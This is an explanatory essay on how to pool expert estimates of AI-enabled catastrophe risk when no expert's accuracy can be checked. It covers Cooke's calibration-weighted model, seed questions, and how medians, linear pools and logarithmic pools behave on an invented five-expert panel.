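# Combining expert judgments of AI danger when no expert's accuracy can be checked

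## Why experts on AI danger are hard to combine

Expert elicitation is the practice of asking specialists to estimate quantities that nobody has measured, then combining their answers into one figure to guide decisions. Analysts have used it on subjects from nuclear safety to terrorism, and researchers now use it to estimate how far an artificial intelligence (AI) model raises the risk of a biological or cyber attack. Experts' estimates of that increase differ by factors of ten to a thousand. In other fields, the best-tested way to handle such disagreement is to weight experts by their record on questions with known answers. Almost no such questions exist for AI hazards, so an analyst has to combine the estimates without knowing which experts are accurate.

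### What analysts ask a panel

Experts are often asked how likely a catastrophe is if a model can do X. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in biosecurity and biology, as well as superforecasters (generalists with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments), to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then to estimate it again supposing that AI could pass various tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median estimate among the 46 experts was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match the best team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. That rise depends on a judgment about uplift, which is how much an AI model raises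 a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with the tools available without it.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks the question into smaller ones. Experts receive a step-by-step model of an attack and estimate each of its parameters, such as how often people try, how likely they are to succeed, and how much harm follows. They make a separate estimate for each level of AI capability and give a written reason for each one. The group then meets to discuss the estimates on which it disagrees most. The experts don't have to reach agreement or change their estimates, so they may still disagree after the meeting, and someone must then combine their numbers.

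The other kind of question is whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Companies word their thresholds differently, but crossing one has concrete consequences. When OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 at its "High" level for cyber risk in April 2026, it introduced deployment safeguards and a "Trusted Access" programme (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

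A developer or regulator wants one answer because the extra safeguards are either in force on the day of release or they aren't. If a panel gives a wide range, the developer has to pick a number from it and will be tempted to pick a low one. The law is of limited help. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 call for developers of the most advanced models to assess large-scale risks but leave the method largely undefined. The EU's code of practice demands "state of the art" methods without defining those either. The paper also notes that some decisions don't need a single figure. Two analyses might disagree widely about the yearly damage from AI-enabled attacks and still rank the possible safeguards in the same order, which is enough for choosing among safeguards but not for deciding whether a model has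 passed a fixed level.

### Probabilities, pools and scores

Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Probability and odds are nearly equal for small risks, but the difference grows with the risk. For example, a probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1.

Percentiles describe the spread of a panel's answers. A quarter of the answers fall below the 25th percentile, and the median, or 50th percentile, is the middle answer. A single expert can also give percentiles for a quantity she is uncertain about. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below her 5th percentile.

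Experts' estimates of the same risk can differ widely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, the 25th percentile was 0.005% and the 75th percentile was 1%, so estimates differed by a factor of 200 even within the middle half of the panel.

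Experts seem to disagree most about AI when they estimate the chance of catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the median ratings of expected harm clustered around "substantial", but the experts gave sharply different probabilities to catastrophic outcomes.

Two common ways to combine experts' probabilities are the linear pool and the logarithmic pool. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities. The logarithmic pool is their weighted geometric average, rescaled to sum to one. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as taking the weighted geometric mean of the experts' odds. When the experts' probabilities differ by orders of magnitude, the two averages can also differ by orders of magnitude.

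Both pools need weights, so an analyst can weight every expert equally or try to find out who deserves more. The usual test is calibration, which is how closely an expert's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated expert gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. To measure calibration, the analyst asks seed questions, which are questions from the experts' field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For example, an analyst who has a reactor's maintenance log might ask a panel on reactor safety how often a certain pump failed last year. Weights based on the experts' scores on such questions are called performance weights.

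Very small probabilities are hard to check even in a field with good records. To check an expert's 0.3% judgments, an analyst needs more than 300 comparable questions before she can expect even one of the events to occur.

### Why seed questions are scarce

Past attacks are the first place to look for known answers to check experts against, but hardly any biological attacks are on record. Anterola and colleagues put the modern base rate of successful, sophisticated biological attacks at effectively zero. They compute risk as the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success. Nobody has observed any of these three quantities for attacks of this kind, so experts can reason carefully about them but can't check their estimates against outcomes.

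Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, contrast models of catastrophic AI misuse with those used in flood insurance. An actuary can test a flood model against flood records, but there are no such records for catastrophic AI misuse. Waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the models, which is to help prevent those events.

Cyber attacks happen every day, so experts can and do draw on vulnerability databases and breach reports. But a seed question needs an answer that the analyst knows, and the yearly damage from cybercrime, for example, is not known precisely. Lukosiute and colleagues (2026), whom Anterola and colleagues cite, estimate it at about $500 billion worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's complaint centre counted $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024. With estimates this uncertain, it would be hard to mark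 an expert wrong for answering $150 billion or $900 billion.

Questions about how much of the damage is due to AI are even harder to answer. Jackson and colleagues observe that public vulnerability trackers typically don't record whether an AI system contributed, and that attacks made without AI become harder to find as attackers come to use it routinely. Estimating uplift requires those attacks for comparison.

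Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, wanted to know whether their cyber experts were overconfident, but had no true answers to check them against. Instead, they compared the width of each expert's ranges with that expert's distance from the panel's aggregate view. They state explicitly that this does not measure calibration against the truth. An expert who confidently disagreed with the panel would look overconfident on this test even if they were right.

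Trials can produce results to check experts' forecasts against, but they are slow and few. For biology, Anterola and colleagues found only one company, Anthropic, running uplift trials with experts, and outsiders cannot replicate them. A separate laboratory trial with novices gave forecasters a result to predict. According to Parry and colleagues, it took eight weeks and 153 participants, and it tested models available in the summer of 2025.

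Frontier models change quickly, so an expert's accuracy on one may not carry over to the next. Developers released at least five newer frontier models between November 2025 and April 2026, according to the release dates that Anterola and colleagues list. The difference between successive models can be large. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in none of its 10 attempts. Mythos Preview, released by the same company two months later, completed it in 6 of 10. Even if an expert had judged the February model perfectly, it is unclear what that would have shown about her view of the April model.

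Some of the answers that could be used to test experts are secret. Companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so an outside analyst can't build seed questions from the results, and insiders who know the results can't be tested fairly on them. A detailed account of which attack step an AI model makes easier would also be useful to attackers. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured publishing the general findings of risk models and sharing the detailed scenarios and parameters only with trusted technical bodies. That seems sensible, but it leaves fewer questions on which anyone could publicly score an expert.

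### No answer yet, or no answer ever

Part of this shortage is temporary. For example, we should know by early 2029 whether a human-caused epidemic killed more than 100,000 people in 2028.

However, the answer may be only weak evidence of which expert is more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gave a 0.005% probability of an outbreak in 2028 and another gave 1%, the lower and upper quartiles of the panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed. If 2028 passes without an outbreak, the first will have given that result a probability of 99.995% and the second 99%, so the result favours the first by a ratio of about 1.01 to 1. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 230 consecutive years without an outbreak to favour the lower forecast by ten to one. A single outbreak would favour the higher forecast by 200 to one.

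Other questions may never have an answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes forecasts of the far future, whose outcomes may be decades off, from forecasts of cause and effect, which forecasters can rarely check against an outcome. One of its examples is the number of Americans who would die of COVID-19 with a mask mandate and without one. The government either imposes the mandate or doesn't, so one of the two forecasts can never be checked.

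Subtracting one conditional forecast from the other doesn't give the effect of the mandate either. Governments may be more likely to impose mandates when deaths are high, so a forecaster who firmly believes that masks prevent deaths could still predict more deaths in years with a mandate.

Uplift is a question of cause and effect, because it compares a world that contains some AI model with the same world lacking it. The survey by Williams and colleagues happens to contain both sorts of question:

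- When will a model match the best team of virologists on the troubleshooting test? Most of the panel thought after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports, so this question could now serve as a seed question.
- Will there be a large human-caused epidemic in 2028? Nobody knows yet.
- How much does a model with that skill add to the risk? No observation will settle this one, since a 2028 in which no such model exists is no longer on offer.

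A regulator most wants an answer to the third question, but even an actual epidemic might not provide much of one. The outbreak question that Parry and colleagues asked covers laboratory accidents as well as deliberate release, and investigators would still have to work out whether an AI model played any part.

Analysts can look for stand-ins, such as trial results or test scores, and hope that experts who predict those well will also do well on the question that matters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes threats to humanity's survival as a field in which feedback on accuracy is slow and good stand-ins are hard to find. Both problems apply almost as much to AI-assisted attacks.

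### An illustrative panel

An invented example makes it easier to compare methods for combining expert judgments. In it, five experts have each estimated the yearly risk that someone uses a certain AI model to cause a catastrophe. The developer must add stronger safeguards if the risk reaches the action level of 1% a year.

| Expert | Yearly risk | Odds | On average, once in | At or above the 1% action level? |
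|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 10,000 years | No |
| B | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 1,000 years | No |
| C | 0.3% | about 1 to 332 | about 333 years | No |
| D | 1% | 1 to 99 | 100 years | Yes, exactly at it |
| E | 10% | 1 to 9 | 10 years | Yes |

Experts A, B and C would let the developer go ahead without the extra safeguards, while D and E would not. D's estimate was 1%, but an estimate of 0.99% would have reversed D's verdict, and D had no evidence that could distinguish the two. A's and E's estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, which is wide but not absurd, given that the middle half of the estimates from a real panel spanned a factor of 200. If E had a long record of being right, the developer should presumably act at once, and if E had a long record of false alarms, E's estimate of 10% should count for little, but none of the five experts has a record of either kind.

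Methods for combining experts' judgments into one answer fall into three families. The first uses a formula to average the experts' numbers as they stand, with equal weights or with weights that reflect some measure of skill. The second is discussion, or behavioural aggregation, in which the experts exchange reasons and revise their views until they reach a group judgment. The third is Bayesian updating, also called the supra-Bayesian method, in which a decision maker starts with her own prior probability, treats each expert's opinion as evidence, and revises the prior by Bayes' rule. To do this, she must judge how reliable each expert is and how far their errors are likely to coincide.

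## Cooke's method of scoring experts on known answers

The classical model is the best-tested way to weight experts by their record. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and his colleagues proposed it in the 1980s, and analysts have since used it on nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, counts 107 panels, averaging 11 experts and 14 seed questions each.

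*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example of a seed question. Analysts asked 48 experts on food-borne illness how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The experts had to give a range narrow enough to be useful, and to be right about how often such ranges contain the truth, but nobody expected them to know the exact number.

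### From percentiles to weights

Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question, including the seed questions. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers fall below her 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. The analyst counts how many of the true answers to the seed questions fell in each interval and compares the resulting percentages with the expected ones.

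Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the formulas. Let M be the number of seed questions and s₁ to s₄ the observed shares of true answers in the four intervals. The distance between the observed and expected splits is

I = s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)

where an empty interval contributes zero. I is zero if the split is exactly 5/45/45/5, and it grows as the split moves away from that. If the expert is well calibrated and the true answers fall into her intervals independently of one another, then 2M × I approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the upper tail of that distribution:

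Calibration score = P(χ²₃ > 2M × I)

In other words, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a split at least this bad through bad luck. Here are the scores for four experts who each answer 10 seed questions:

| True answers in the four intervals | Outside the 90% range | 2M × I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
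| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

For the last expert, each outer interval contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05), or 0.54, and each middle interval contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), or −0.16. The four contributions add up to 0.75, which we multiply by 20 to get 15.0. A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 15.0 about 0.2% of the time.

The second expert's 0.83 is the highest possible score with 10 seeds. A score of 1 would require half an answer to fall in some intervals, so it takes at least 20 seeds. Analysts usually call an expert "statistically accurate" if she scores above 0.05, which is a lenient standard when there are few seeds. The third expert meets it even though her 90% ranges missed four of the ten answers.

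Small differences between good scores mean little. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who give identical 5th and 95th percentiles on 10 questions. Getting four medians exactly right lowers one expert's score from 0.83 to 0.39, because the method counts a true answer equal to the median as falling in the interval below it. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues point out in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that an expert who gets nine of ten medians exactly right could fail the 0.05 test.

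An expert could also earn a respectable calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so the method has a second score, for information. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains all the experts' percentiles (and the true answer, if it is a seed question) and usually extends it by 10% at each end. Let r₁ to r₄ be the fractions of this range that an expert's four intervals cover. Her information score on that question is

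0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

and the analyst averages it over the questions. It is zero for an expert who spreads her probability evenly over the whole range. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and the narrower 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14. Width isn't quite everything, though. Percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

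If the answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, analysts usually measure information on a logarithmic scale instead. Hanea and Nane say that only experience supports this choice, not theory. The choice could matter for AI risk, where estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of her two scores, unless her calibration score is below a cut-off α:

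Weight ∝ calibration score × information score, if the calibration score is at least α; otherwise 0

Calibration affects the product much more than information does. Suppose the expert with two misses has an average information score of 0.55, and the expert with six misses has 1.14. Their products are about 0.46 and 0.002, so the second expert would get less than half a percent of the weight even with no cut-off. Experts gain little weight by giving narrow ranges if those ranges keep missing the true values.

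The analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off. Each choice produces a different linear pool of the experts' distributions, and the analyst scores that pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then keeps the pool with the highest product of calibration and information scores. Often only one or two experts have any weight in that pool. In a common variant, the analyst uses the information score for each question separately, so that an expert gets less weight on questions where she gives wide ranges.

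Experts with zero weight can still affect the result, because their percentiles help set the range for each question. Hanea and Nane describe a panel on ice sheets in which only two experts had any weight. Removing a third expert, whose weight was zero, cut the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

### Do the weights improve the answer?

Most experts fail the calibration test. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of the 322 experts in studies before 2006 scored below 0.05. In the 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015, fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, according to Colson and Cooke (2018) in *Expert Elicitation*.

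The same 33 studies are the main evidence on whether performance weights help. Each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions, and the clients included the British government and the US Department of Homeland Security. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gave each pool a combined score by multiplying its calibration and information scores. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, and it was typically 3.4 times as high.

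That result is not decisive, because performance weights were likely to win. The analyst used the same seed questions to set the weights and to evaluate them, and chose the cut-off that maximised the score.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on questions that were not used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and tested the experts' combined judgment on the removed question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about one time in five.

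In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) applied the same technique to a larger set of studies. The performance-weighted pool's score dropped considerably, and it no longer clearly beat equal weights. Both pools beat trusting the best expert alone. Lin and Cheng doubted that seed questions were worth writing and scoring.

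Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Removing a question erases the mistakes of the experts who got it wrong, so they gain weight in the pool that is then tested on that question. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance, the other gives it 20%, and the analyst weights them by how probable each made the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails, the experts have equal weights and the pool gives heads 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert's weight becomes four times the second's, and the pool gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. If she removes a head instead, the pool gives the missing head 32%. Over all ten tosses, this makes the removed results almost 90 times less probable than they would be under equal weights.

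The bias is real, but this example is close to a worst case because the two experts are equally good, so unequal weights can only do harm.

*Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) reports a different test. Cooke took the 13 usable studies with at least 16 seed questions, split each study's questions in half, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. He gives the probability of that happening by luck as 0.0012, but this is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is 0.0047, which is still small, although the two comparisons from each study share the same experts and so aren't really independent.

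Colson and Cooke later ran a more thorough test on the 33 studies. They set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested the pool on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. With 10 seeds, there are 45 splits. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in a thousand, but the typical advantage fell from a factor of 3.4 to a factor of 1.4. In individual studies, performance weights scored anywhere from less than half to more than seven times as high as equal weights.

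By 2020 the collection had grown to 49 studies with 530 experts, and Cooke and his co-authors found that performance weights did better in 42 of the studies. So I think the claim that they usually do better on this measure is now well supported.

It is less clear whether this is the right measure. On the test questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. Performance weights scored better overall because their ranges were narrower, and Cooke and colleagues note that doubling the information score roughly halves the length of a 90% range. Whether narrower ranges are worth a lower calibration score depends on the decision. A regulator who mostly fears that the true risk lies above her range might prefer a wider one.

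Hemming and colleagues found the same pattern in a study of the Great Barrier Reef. They asked 58 experts, in eight groups, 13 questions about future monitoring results, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a reef would find. Only 23 of the experts were statistically accurate. Performance weighting did not raise the typical group's calibration score above the 0.36 it had with equal weights, but the better versions raised its information score from 1.14 to about 1.6. They conclude that improvement can't be guaranteed in advance.

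Clemen had also asked whether the scores encourage experts to report their beliefs honestly on each question. Cooke answers that rewarding individual answers and building a good pool are different goals. In his example, two weather forecasters each make 1,000 forecasts of rain, 100 at each of ten levels from 5% to 95%. It rains after 5% of the first forecaster's 5% forecasts, 15% of the 15% forecasts, and so on. With the second forecaster, it never rains after a forecast below 50% and always rains after one above 50%. The quadratic score, a standard rule that marks each forecast separately, favours the second forecaster by 0.835 to 0.665, even though her probabilities are badly calibrated.

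Cooke regards this as a defect of the quadratic score. But anyone who knew the second forecaster's record could use her forecasts to predict the rain perfectly, so she is arguably the more valuable of the two. Either way, assessing the forecasters requires a record of their forecasts and the actual weather.

### How many seed questions are enough?

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, regardless of how many other questions the panel had to answer. Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15 if the panel meets for a day or more and has no more than 35 other questions. They say these numbers come from practice, not from proper studies.

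A study benefits from having more than ten seed questions. The chi-square approximation is poor with only ten, and Colson and Cooke found that removing a single question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. In their tests, the weights stayed volatile until they used about 70% of a study's seed questions.

Studies with more seeds didn't gain more from performance weights (rank correlation 0.01), but each study had only 7 to 17 seeds, so this is weak evidence about panels with three seeds or thirty. The quality of the best expert mattered far more. Among the 49 studies, performance weights typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weights when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and only 1.2 times as high when it was below.

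These numbers apply to quantities on a continuous scale, such as a count or a percentage. Hanea and Nane mention a version of the model for yes-or-no events, but it needs many more seeds and analysts have rarely used it. This is a problem for a panel that gives a single probability of catastrophe. The method better suits a panel that estimates the steps of an attack separately, since experts can give percentiles for a quantity such as the number of attempts per year.

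### What a panel loses without seeds

Cooke's method needs seed questions to set the experts' weights, and those weights can decide the outcome. In the illustrative panel, the equally weighted average of the five estimates is 2.28% a year, above the 1% action level. If expert E failed a calibration test and was dropped, the average of the other four would be 0.35%, and the developer could go ahead without stronger safeguards. If only E passed, the estimate would be 10%. Without seed questions, nobody can tell which of these cases applies.

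The analyst also can't tell whether a narrow range reflects knowledge or overconfidence. Many experts fail the test even in fields with good data, so it would be rash to assume a panel on AI risk is well calibrated.

Cooke used 40 panels with 698 experts to test whether agreement with the group can substitute for seed questions in identifying accurate experts. He measured agreement by whether experts' 90% ranges caught or missed the same true answers. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues tended to be the more accurate ones in panels that were accurate overall, but the less accurate ones in inaccurate panels. An analyst would therefore need seed questions to establish whether the panel was accurate before she could learn anything from agreement. The same difficulty affects the cyber-risk study that compared each expert with the panel's aggregate view.

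The last loss is the check on the pooled answer. Here the record is more encouraging. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the equally weighted linear pool scored below 0.05 only once, even though most of the individual experts did. Experts miss in different directions, and a linear pool of their distributions is wide enough to cover many of their mistakes. (Averaging their percentiles instead gives much narrower ranges and loses a good deal of this protection.)

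An equally weighted linear pool is therefore a reasonable default for a panel with no seed questions. But all 33 panels worked in fields where somebody had measured the answers to at least some questions, and their experts had presumably learned from such measurements. Experts on AI-assisted attacks have had little chance to learn this way, so their pool could be inaccurate without anyone noticing.

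### Can questions from a neighbouring topic stand in?

If there are no seed questions on AI-assisted attacks, an analyst could try questions on a closely related subject. Hanea and Nane prefer questions that ask for predictions within the experts' exact subject. They consider questions about past results in that subject and predictions in an adjacent one both reasonable, and questions about past results in an adjacent subject a last resort.

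Analysts who use Cooke's method define a subject narrowly. If the panel must estimate Salmonella infections across a whole country, even questions about infections in its provinces count as only adjacent to the subject. In another case, analysts wanted to know how a certain parasite affects a certain species of oyster. They had no data on that combination, so they asked about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. For AI risk, no questions with known answers are nearly as close to the subject.

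The test questions could come from general virology. An analyst could ask biosecurity experts how many cases of a disease a health agency will report next month, and have the answers soon. Good scores would show that the experts know their field and can judge their own uncertainty in it. But virologists have no special knowledge of criminals or software, and the risk from an AI model also depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how much a chatbot helps a novice, and whether the safeguards hold.

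Benchmark dates, such as when a model would match the best virologists on the troubleshooting test, could also serve as calibration questions, and there are plenty of them. But these questions are closely related. If asked for ten such dates, an expert who underestimates the pace of AI progress will probably be late on all of them, while the calibration score treats her ten errors as independent. Ten benchmark dates may therefore provide little more information than one or two unrelated questions. They would also mainly identify the experts who expected fast progress, and those experts could still be wrong about how much harm a capable model adds.

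The weights carry over to the questions of interest only if the experts who do best on the seed questions also do best on those. There is good evidence that skill lasts from one question to another within a panel. Cooke and colleagues tested whether differences between experts were just luck by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. If they were, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones. Shuffling almost never produced the differences seen in the real panels, with probabilities between one in a million and one in a trillion.

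However, this evidence compares seed questions with other seed questions from the same field. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that the quantities a panel was convened to estimate are rarely observed, so even ordinary applications mostly assume that performance on the seeds carries over to the target questions. That assumption is bigger when the seeds come from a neighbouring subject, and Hanea and Nane write that researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate to such subjects. They also insist that seeds have the same format as the real questions, and cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

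Seed questions from adjacent fields may be more useful for catching bad judges than for ranking good ones. Suppose a virologist's 90% ranges miss six out of ten answers in virology, where she has data and regular feedback. Her ranges are probably no better for AI-assisted attacks, where she has neither, so an analyst could reasonably widen them or ask her to reconsider them. If she misses only one, she has shown that she can judge her uncertainty about virology. That is a much weaker reason to give her most of the weight on a question about AI than six misses are to widen her ranges.

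## Two panels on AI-assisted epidemics and the choice of average

An analyst without seed questions will usually weight every expert equally, but she still has to choose which average to use. Two 2025 studies of AI-assisted epidemics used medians. On the illustrative panel, the median is 0.3% a year and the mean is 2.3%, so whether the developer has to add safeguards depends on which one she uses.

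### What the two panels reported

Williams and colleagues asked about 13 hypothetical AI capabilities. If AI matched the best virologists, the experts' median rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. Several other capabilities had about the same effect, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' median was 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% when they assumed that developers kept their models' weights private and guarded them against misuse, and that sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders.

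The charts in the study's summary show a 95% confidence interval around each median. This interval estimates how far the median might have moved if the researchers had recruited different but similar experts, not how much the experts disagree. With 46 answers, such an interval usually runs from about the 16th lowest answer to the 16th highest, so the 15 answers at either end could be far more extreme without changing it. The ordinary average, by contrast, would have been above 1% if just five of the 46 experts had said 10%, whatever the others said.

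Quartiles narrow down the ordinary average, but the remaining range can be wide. Parry and colleagues published a median and quartiles for a nearly identical question, and those figures are consistent with an ordinary average anywhere from about 0.3% to 25%.

A change in the median also doesn't show how many experts changed their minds. Suppose three experts put a risk at 0.1%, 0.3% and 3%. They then learn that AI has gained some new ability, and the expert with the lowest estimate raises it to 1.5% while the other two keep theirs. The median rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, even though two of the three experts think the new ability makes no difference to the risk. The example is contrived, but it shows that a fivefold rise in the median doesn't necessarily mean that the typical expert thinks the risk has risen fivefold.

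Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, studied a narrower threat, in which one person or a group of up to five deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, estimated how many people could make a virus without being stopped, how often they would try, and how likely an attempt is to cause an epidemic. Multiplying these gave a yearly risk of 0.15%. The risk rose to 1.05% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus and helped them plan an attack. He also estimated how many people such an epidemic would kill, and used this to calculate expected deaths per year.

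Six subject experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the model. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on their forecasts. They read a draft of his reasoning, gave a 5th and 95th percentile for each parameter, and saw the risk their answers implied. They could then give an overall estimate that differed from the model's, and revise it after seeing a summary of the other reviewers' answers and reasons. Righetti acknowledges that the draft may have anchored them to his numbers, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than if they had not read it.

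Righetti charted each reviewer's ranges without naming the reviewers. For several parameters, some reviewers' 90% ranges didn't overlap. He pooled the ranges by taking the median across reviewers at each of the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

| | Yearly risk today (90% range) | With the AI abilities (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
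| The six experts only | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |

Righetti regards the reviewers' results as similar to his own, which is fair given how wide the ranges are. But if safeguards were required at 1%, a developer would need them under his estimate but not under theirs.

Taking a separate median for each question can also produce inconsistent answers. The experts' median probability tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected yearly deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Some experts may have thought that less skilled attackers would cause less deadly epidemics, as several reviewers argued. But the mismatch can appear even if every expert is consistent, because the median answers to different questions may come from different experts.

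### Pooling the illustrative panel

Let p₁ to pₙ be the experts' probabilities and w₁ to wₙ their weights, which add up to 1. The pooled probability p is

Linear pool: p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Logarithmic pool: p/(1 − p) = (p₁/(1 − p₁))^w₁ × (p₂/(1 − p₂))^w₂ × … × (pₙ/(1 − pₙ))^wₙ

With weights of 1/5 each, the linear pool for the illustrative panel is 2.28%, as found earlier. The logarithmic pool is easiest to compute by averaging the logarithms of the odds. In base 10 these are −4.00, −3.00, −2.52, −2.00 and −0.95, and their average is −2.49. That corresponds to odds of 0.0032 to 1, or a probability of 0.32%.

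A trimmed mean is another option. The analyst drops the highest and lowest answers and takes the ordinary average of the rest. Here is how all four methods respond to changes in the panel:

| Panel | Linear | Logarithmic | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five experts | 2.28% | 0.32% | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| Without E (10%) | 0.35% | 0.13% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Without A (0.01%) | 2.85% | 0.76% | 0.65% | 0.65% |
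| A says 0.0001% | 2.28% | 0.13% | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| A says 0 | 2.28% | 0 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| E says 50% | 10.28% | 0.49% | 0.30% | 0.47% |

E contributes 88% of the linear pool's total. On a panel of five, any expert who says 5% or more brings the linear pool to at least 1%, whatever the others say. A panel on earthquake risk at nuclear plants had much the same problem. E would have to say 97% to bring the logarithmic pool up to 1%.

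The logarithmic pool is much more sensitive to A's estimate than the linear pool is. If A's estimate falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the logarithmic pool falls by more than half. The linear pool barely changes, because A was already contributing almost nothing to it.

The median is C's estimate, no matter how extreme A and E are. If that estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%, the median would reach the action level, while the linear pool would rise by only 0.14 percentage points. Although trimming removes one expert from each end, removing A hardly affects an arithmetic average, so the effect of trimming this panel comes mainly from removing E.

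### Do the parts add up to the whole?

Alex Mennen defends the linear pool in the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds*. One argument is that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events should add up. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen. Each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. The logarithmic pool gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. The linear pool gives each of them a third, as it should. (Medians do worse than either, with 25% each and a total of 75%.)

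Some of Mennen's readers replied that the analyst can rescale the three numbers to add up to 100%. Mennen objects that the answer would then depend on what else the analyst asked. An outcome would get 32.5% if the analyst asked about it alone and 33.3% if she asked about all three, although nobody had learned anything new.

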